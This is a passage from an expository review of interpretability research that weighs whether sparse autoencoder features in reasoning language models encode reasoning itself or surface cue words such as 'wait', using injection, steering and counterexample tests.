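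Comparing the datasets shows the disagreement more directly. Mean concentration was always higher on General Inquiry than on s1K-1.1, but the average injection effect was lower in six of the seven cases.

The two measures can disagree because concentration is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on the top 30 tokens, while injection tests whether inserting those tokens turns the feature on. This is the same distinction as between specificity and sensitivity.

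The layer 22 feature of Gemma-3-4B that is active on *I* in "First, I need to" shows how this can happen. Nearly all of its activation presumably falls on one very common token, so its concentration should be close to 1. Yet Ma and colleagues classified it as context-dependent. Inserting *I* into a recipe produces little activation because the feature also requires *First* and the comma.

The trigram strategy could have caught this feature by inserting "First, I", but it inserts only one of ten trigrams, and the trigram list is the noisiest of the three. Some features may therefore be classified as context-dependent only because the test didn't insert the right phrase often enough. This makes a finding that tokens activate a feature more reliable than a finding that they don't.

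Conversely, a token-driven feature can fall below the threshold of 0.5 for high dependence on tokens. Suppose a feature responds equally to 200 equally common mathematical symbols. Its top 30 tokens then have only 15% of its activation mass, but inserting any three of the symbols turns the feature on. Such features may be more common on s1K-1.1, which consists of maths problems, and phrases like "First, I need to" may be more common on General Inquiry. This would explain the difference between the datasets, though nobody seems to have tested it.

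Correlations between averages can also hide a relation that holds across individual features. Within a single configuration, the more concentrated features might still respond most to injection. Plotting concentration against $d$ for each of the 100 candidates would show whether they do. Without that plot, high concentration is a poor reason to skip the injection test.

### Sufficient, but perhaps not necessary

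A large injection effect is evidence that the inserted tokens are enough to activate the feature in some of the texts tested. A ranking alone does not show this. The result applies to short web texts with a few words inserted, often at the front, and may not hold for the same words in a long conversation.

Injection doesn't test whether the tokens are necessary to activate a feature. A feature might be active on *wait* and also whenever a writer admits a mistake in other words. Inserting *wait* would activate the feature, so it would count as token-driven, although the word accounts for only part of its behaviour. To test necessity, one would have to take reasoning text that activates the feature and remove the word while keeping the meaning.

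Lin and colleagues adapted a test of this kind. For each text that activates a feature, they measured the activation on a paraphrase and on a version with the same tokens in random order. They then computed how much of the original activation each version retains:

$$R = \frac{z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{new}}$ is the activation on the changed text, $z_{\text{orig}}$ the activation on the original and $z_{\text{base}}$ the activation on an unrelated text. A feature's score is its median retention under paraphrase minus its median retention under shuffling. A feature that detects only the word *wait* would keep its activation in the shuffled text and lose it in a paraphrase that avoids the word, so its score would be close to −1.

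The median score rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent class. The two tests therefore give the same order of classes, even though one adds tokens and the other removes or rearranges them. However, shuffling also changes what comes before every token, so a detector of *wait* that is sensitive to broken grammar could lose activation as a side effect.

Injection measures how a feature responds to the input, but not how the feature affects the output. Testing whether the model needs the feature requires removing it, as Cho and colleagues did with features tied to a single token. Removing a feature for a number or digit lowered the logit of its token by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.22 for function words and 0.06 for content nouns. Features that respond equally well to injection could differ this much in their effect on the output.

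The hardest question is what a token-driven feature represents. Lin and colleagues argue that a high-level feature should stay off when the trigger word is present without its usual meaning. That is a reasonable standard for a perfect detector, but a feature may detect a real concept imperfectly. For example, *wait* is good evidence that a writer is about to reconsider. A person who read "Wait, but let" at the top of a recipe might expect second thoughts, and then drop that expectation a few words later. A feature that represents second thoughts could do the same, turning on at *wait* and off again once the recipe continues.

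Such a feature would count as token-driven, because the test compares whole texts and a brief activation is enough. A detector of the word *wait* could give the same result. Telling the two apart would require texts that express second thoughts without the usual words, and texts that contain those words in a context that rules out second thoughts from the start, such as "The wait at the clinic was two hours."

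## What features that survive injection represent

Some of the candidate features that Ma and colleagues tested barely reacted when their top tokens were inserted into ordinary text. Such a feature might respond to reasoning, but it might also respond to a phrase longer than the inserted ones or to a style of writing.

*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026; first posted March 2025) makes the strongest case that SAE features can represent reasoning. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Ma and colleagues later used the same SAE.

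### Choosing features by the words around them

Galichin and colleagues started from a list of ten words. To build it, they compared R1's written reasoning with ordinary step-by-step solutions to the same problems, looked for words that were much more frequent in R1's text, removed those common in books, and picked the final ten by hand. AIRI, the institute behind the study, mentions *wait*, *maybe*, *alternatively* and *however* as typical of such reasoning.

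They then drew a window around each occurrence of these words, from two tokens before to three tokens after. Let $R$ be all positions inside the windows, $N$ all other positions, and $\bar f_i(R)$ the mean activation of feature $i$ over $R$. The feature's score is

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\bar f_i(R)}{\sum_j \bar f_j(R)}\,H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\bar f_i(N)}{\sum_j \bar f_j(N)}$$

The two fractions are the feature's shares of the SAE's total mean activation, one near the reasoning words and the other elsewhere. $H_i$ is the normalised entropy of the feature's activation across the ten words. It is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten and 0 if it is active around only one. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.7.

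The entropy factor excludes detectors of a single word, because a feature that is active only around *wait* cannot get a positive score. A feature that is equally active around two of the ten words keeps 43% of the first term, and one equally active around five keeps 78%. Shallow patterns can still score well. A comma often follows *wait*, *however* and *alternatively*, so a feature for commas after a one-word opening could rank highly.

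The top 0.3% of the SAE's features gave 200 candidates. The researchers read each candidate's strongest examples and looked at which logits it changed. They kept 46 that seemed to correspond to uncertainty, exploration or reflection, so the final selection depended heavily on human judgement.

### Steering as evidence

To see what these features do, Galichin and colleagues added a feature's direction, scaled to twice the feature's maximum activation, to the model's internal state while it was writing. They first tested all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or lowered it slightly, and eight lowered it by up to four points.

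They then tested the best nine, and one that shortened the model's reasoning, on two more benchmarks: the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The model answered each question four times, and the most common answer counted. These are four of the seven features they report in detail:

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per MATH-500 problem |
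|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3,400 |

The abstract reports a 2.2% gain on benchmarks and 20.5% longer reasoning, but these numbers come from different features. Feature 4395 produced the 2.2-point gain on MATH-500 with only 5% more text, while feature 16778 produced the extra length and a gain of 0.8 points. Longer reasoning can't explain all the gains, because feature 61104 gave by far the largest gain on AIME and made the reasoning shorter on all three benchmarks.

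Chance might explain some of these gains. On AIME, the number of correct answers rose from 16 to 20. On MATH-500, the 2.2-point gain is about 1.5 standard errors if one treats the two runs as independent, and the researchers had used that benchmark to pick the features. They did not use AIME or GPQA to pick them, so it is more persuasive that six of the seven features raised accuracy on both. But all six were compared with the same unsteered run, so if that run was slightly unlucky, every feature would look better than it is. Steering with random features at the same strength would be a good control, but the main results compare steering only with no steering.

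Even if the gains are real, they wouldn't show that the features represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which replacing a model's end-of-thinking token with *wait* substantially raised accuracy on AIME-style problems. A feature that only made the model write *wait* more often might therefore raise accuracy too.

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) raises the same difficulty. Steering with the features it selects improved accuracy by seven percentage points, partly by moving models from a wrong approach to a right one. But the method first keeps only features that raise the logits of keywords for a reasoning strategy, then ranks those by how well they control the model.

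Copying features from one run to another avoids part of this problem. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein took features from runs in which a Pythia model was prompted to reason step by step and swapped them into runs without such a prompt, which raised the log-probability of the answer. But the increase may come from a partial result that the features carried over rather than from a general representation of reasoning.

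Ma and colleagues also tried steering, but only with the three candidates that had the highest Cohen's d in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B:

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

They describe the results as "minimal changes or degradations", and their summary for the ICML website reports little effect on benchmarks. At most, this is true of feature 578. Injecting feature 1053 cut the GPQA score by 24 points, to well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

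A steering experiment that damages the model is weak evidence about what the feature represents. Both studies used twice the maximum activation, but Galichin and colleagues had first tried several strengths on their own model, and the same strength may be too high for Gemma. The drops in Gemma therefore don't contradict the gains in the DeepSeek model or support the view that the candidates are harmless word detectors.

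Removing features has a similar problem. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed features that seemed critical for reasoning and found that this also severely impaired the model's ability to produce formal output. The paper concludes that the same features encode both reasoning and format. But it chose features with a very large total activation, and removing any such feature might disrupt the output.

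### Are the features missing from the base model?

Galichin and colleagues also asked whether the features exist before a model learns to reason at length. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, the base model, using general text. They then continued training after switching to the reasoning model, to reasoning text, or to both in turn. They counted a feature as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of some feature in the new SAE.

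| Model | Text | Present, of the 200 candidates | Present, of the 46 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | General | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning | General | 9% | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning | 17% | 4% |
| Reasoning, after training on reasoning text with the base model | Reasoning | 78% | 60% |
| Reasoning, after training on general text with the reasoning model | Reasoning | 73% | 51% |

They conclude that most of these features emerge only after reasoning training. The contrast is large, and a plain detector of *wait* already present in the base model would probably have appeared in the third row.

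However, the original SAE was trained on the reasoning model, with reasoning text as half of its data. The last two rows come closest to those conditions, so many of its features should reappear there, whether or not they concern reasoning. Repeating the comparison with 200 random features would show how much of the increase is specific to the candidates. Even under the best conditions, 40% of the selected features were missing, which the researchers attribute to continuing an SAE's training instead of training one from scratch.

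A direction can also exist in a model without its own SAE feature. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) argues that reasoning training repurposes existing representations. It mainly measures backtracking by the share of words that are *wait* or *hmm*. The study checked this measure against human and GPT-4o judgements, but a feature that promoted only those two words would still score well.

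### What would count as a reasoning feature

These disagreements depend partly on what "represents reasoning" means. Ma and colleagues give an explicit definition, under which a genuine reasoning feature has to meet three conditions:

- It is reliably active on reasoning in many fields and much less active on other text.
- It stays off when ordinary text merely contains phrases that are common in reasoning.
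- Its activation stays about the same when a paraphrase changes the wording and keeps the logic.

They call this definition intentionally strict. A feature has to cover many fields, so one that is active only when a model checks an equation by substituting the answer back would probably fail, even if it tracked that kind of checking perfectly. The definition suits the claim that a single feature represents reasoning in general, but Galichin and colleagues mostly make narrower claims, about uncertainty, exploration and reflection.

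Ma and colleagues may also have limited what they could find by cutting each text to 64 tokens, probably keeping the beginning. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) lists several behaviours in the reasoning of DeepSeek's models. One of them, rephrasing the task and setting out initial thoughts, typically comes at the start. Backtracking needs earlier steps to return to, so 64 tokens will seldom contain it, and a backtracking feature would have little chance of becoming a candidate.

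### Writing counterexamples

Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to try to prove each feature that survived injection wrong. In every configuration, they tested all the surviving features, or a random 20 if there were more than 20. They gave Gemini each feature's top tokens and n-grams, and some reasoning texts marked with the feature's activation on each token. Gemini then generated a hypothesis about what pattern the feature detects.

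It then wrote five pieces of ordinary text that contain the pattern without any reasoning, and five paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning texts that avoid the pattern and keep the meaning. The researchers ran all ten through the model they were studying. Let $A$ be the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. The counterexamples had to satisfy

$$\text{ordinary text: } a > 0.5A \qquad\qquad \text{paraphrase: } a < 0.05A$$

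where $a$ is the highest activation anywhere in the new text. If $A$ is 100, an ordinary text has to exceed 50, and a paraphrase has to stay below 5. The paraphrase threshold is generous to the feature, which can lose over nine tenths of its maximum activation without failing. The process stopped once there were three valid counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then gave a final interpretation, and the verdict took all the evidence into account.

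None of the 248 features from the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. None of the 117 additional features from Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma-2 models qualified either.

Feature 13118 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B activates strongly on a text that explains how to multiply 63 by 400 by multiplying by 4 and then by 100, and on another that works out the time between two points on a clock in stages. A reader might well label the feature "breaking a problem into steps".

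Gemini interpreted the feature as responding to words such as *separately* and *individually* in step-by-step text. A passage it wrote about packing china, which begins "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately," activated the feature strongly, as did similar passages about curling hair and ironing shirts. A paraphrase of the clock problem did not activate it, even though the paraphrase still counted the minutes up to eleven and added the remaining hour.

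The description "breaking a problem into steps" is too broad, because a problem can be broken into steps without activating the feature. The feature might detect only a few words, or it might represent handling things one part at a time, which curling hair section by section and multiplying in stages have in common. Testing the feature on texts with phrases such as "one by one" or "each in turn" would help to decide between these readings.

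Ma and colleagues report the results for all 20 features they tested in this configuration. About half of the interpretations involve first-person planning phrases such as "I need to". Two features are described in almost the same way, as detectors of *I* in "First, I need to". One of these activates at about 677 both on plans for solving a problem and on a plan to wipe a table.

Some of the interpretations are hard to reconcile with the injection test. Gemini described at least four of the 20 features as responding to vocabulary regardless of context, including one for nouns such as *process*, *problem* and *topic*. If that is right, inserting those words should have activated the feature. Perhaps ordinary texts already contain so many such words that adding three more makes little difference. If so, a feature can count as context-dependent even though it mostly responds to individual words.

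### How fair the test is

Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three of each, so a good but imperfect feature could still yield a full set. If the attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance of finding at least three counterexamples of one kind is 89%, and the chance of finding three of both kinds is 79%.

Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 115 of them needed no more than two. If nine out of ten attempts on a feature fail, the chance of three successes of each kind within two rounds is only about 0.5%, so most of the tested features were not close to surviving injection. Three features reached the limit of ten rounds and would be interesting to examine individually.

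A more serious problem is that some of the supposedly non-reasoning texts contain reasoning. The definition counts deliberative planning as reasoning, yet one counterexample, about assembling a bookshelf, contains the sentence "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece." The writer then plans to look for holes near the edge, which is a simple inference from evidence. A feature for planning should be active on this text.

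The paraphrases also vary in quality. One that turned off a detector of "First, I need to" keeps the full argument that Lily lost a stamp, so subtraction is the right step, and 6 minus 1 leaves 5. Another reduces a plan for discussing the ethics of AI to a single statement about where the risks are greatest, so a feature that responds to planning should turn off on it. Judges who don't know the purpose of the texts could check which paraphrases still contain reasoning.

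Ma and colleagues also describe no positive control, which here would be a feature already known to respond to meaning and so expected to pass the test. Without one, the result of 0 out of 248 could reflect either the features themselves or a test that no feature could pass.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) suggests where to find such controls. It describes features in a structured language that distinguishes exact strings, forms of one word, and fields of related meaning, such as colour terms. Gemini could try to stop a colour feature from activating by replacing *red* with *crimson*, and to activate it with text that mentions no colours. A feature like the one for addition in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to what a function does rather than its name, would be an even better control. If Gemini produced three counterexamples of each kind for these features too, the test would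 be too strict.

A valid counterexample shows that a proposed label fails, but the label Gemini offers in its place could also be wrong and needs its own test. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) note in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic explanations tend to be too broad.

### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might find *wait* more easily than the reasoning that accompanies it. Suppose the internal state during reasoning is

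$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is a fixed direction for the cue, and $g$ is the varied content of the reasoning. The content is random and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, all perpendicular to $v_1$ and to each other. Its average squared length is 1, so $b^2$ is the average energy of the varied part.

The model of the SAE already knows all these directions and only has to choose an activation $z_i$ for each. It minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute activations. Because the directions are perpendicular, it can treat each one separately. If $x_i$ is the component of $h$ along direction $i$, it minimises $(x_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda|z_i|$. For positive $z_i$, setting the derivative to zero gives $z_i = x_i - \lambda/2$. In general,

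$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\left(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0\right)$$

Every component shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and any component smaller than that disappears.

Now let the cue have size $b$, let there be 100 varied directions, and let the penalty $\lambda$ be $0.5b$. The cue shrinks from $b$ to $0.75b$ and keeps 56% of its energy. The varied part has the same average energy, but each of its 100 components has a standard deviation of only $0.1b$. A component has to exceed $0.25b$, or 2.5 standard deviations, to survive at all, and only about 1.2% do. The theorem bounds the share of varied energy that remains:

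$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\ge 2} z_i^2\right]}{b^2} \le \frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density. With $u = 2.5$, the bound is 1.4% and the exact value is about 0.24%. The cue is still clearly visible, but almost none of the content is.

The size of the effect depends on the penalty. At $\lambda = 0.1b$, about 42% of the varied energy would survive. For TopK SAEs with $K$ active features, Ma and colleagues prove a separate bound:

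$$\frac{K}{k-1}\left(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\right)$$

With 100 varied directions and $K = 32$, this is about 4, or 400% of the energy, so it rules nothing out. It is informative only if $K$ is very small compared with the number of directions.

The theorem shows that an SAE of this kind favours stable directions, but it assumes that the cue has one and reasoning does not. $v_1$ can be any direction that is present at the same strength every time, whether or not it represents a word. A stable direction for "now reasoning" would therefore survive just as well as one for *wait*.

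It also matters that all the varied directions are slightly active at once. If each moment of reasoning instead used just one of the 100 directions, at strength $b$, that component would shrink to $0.75b$, like the cue, and the SAE could have a separate feature for each kind of content. Researchers use SAEs because they expect internal states to have this sparse structure, but whether reasoning has it is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues call their analysis stylised and say it doesn't fully describe how SAEs train.

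By contrast, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* steers behaviours such as backtracking along single directions, which assumes that these behaviours have stable directions. Such a direction could still partly encode a cue word such as *wait*, which is common in backtracking passages.

### Mixed features and reasoning spread over many

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to single features selected by comparing reasoning with ordinary text. Their results don't rule out that a feature responds partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or that many features carry the information jointly. In the first version, from January 2026, they concluded that features selected this way primarily capture linguistic correlates of reasoning. In the ICML version, they conclude more cautiously that sparse decompositions can favour such correlates in the settings they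 studied.

Their results don't directly refute Galichin and colleagues either. Both groups used the same SAE for the DeepSeek model but selected features by different methods and from different text. Nobody seems to have run the counterexample test on the 46 features Galichin and colleagues selected, although that would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

Other work supports the possibility that information about reasoning is spread over many features. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) trains an SAE on whole reasoning steps. Given all of a step's features, a small neural network could predict whether the step was correct at least 10% more accurately than always guessing the more common answer. A token ranking for any one of those features might look unremarkable.

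Features that predict reasoning quality can also be confounded. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward examples of reasoning with 1,000 low-reward ones, which avoids contrasting reasoning with web text. But the high-reward examples had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the low-reward ones, so a feature that separates the two groups may only track whether the model reached the end of a solution.

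Looking at the internal state before *wait* appears is one way to rule out a detector of the word. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues did this with the same DeepSeek model and found a small set of features that promote or suppress *wait* as the next token. A feature active before the word cannot be responding to that occurrence, but it could still be responding to whatever usually comes before *wait*, such as the end of a sentence.

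It would be better still to identify backtracking without relying on words, as *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) does for models that reason in their internal states instead of in writing. It counts a backtracking event if the model ranks one answer highest for at least three steps, later ranks another highest for at least three steps, and finally gives the second answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of these events, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. For a model that writes out its reasoning, one could measure its highest-ranked answer after every sentence and check whether a candidate feature is active when that answer changes, with and without a *wait* nearby.
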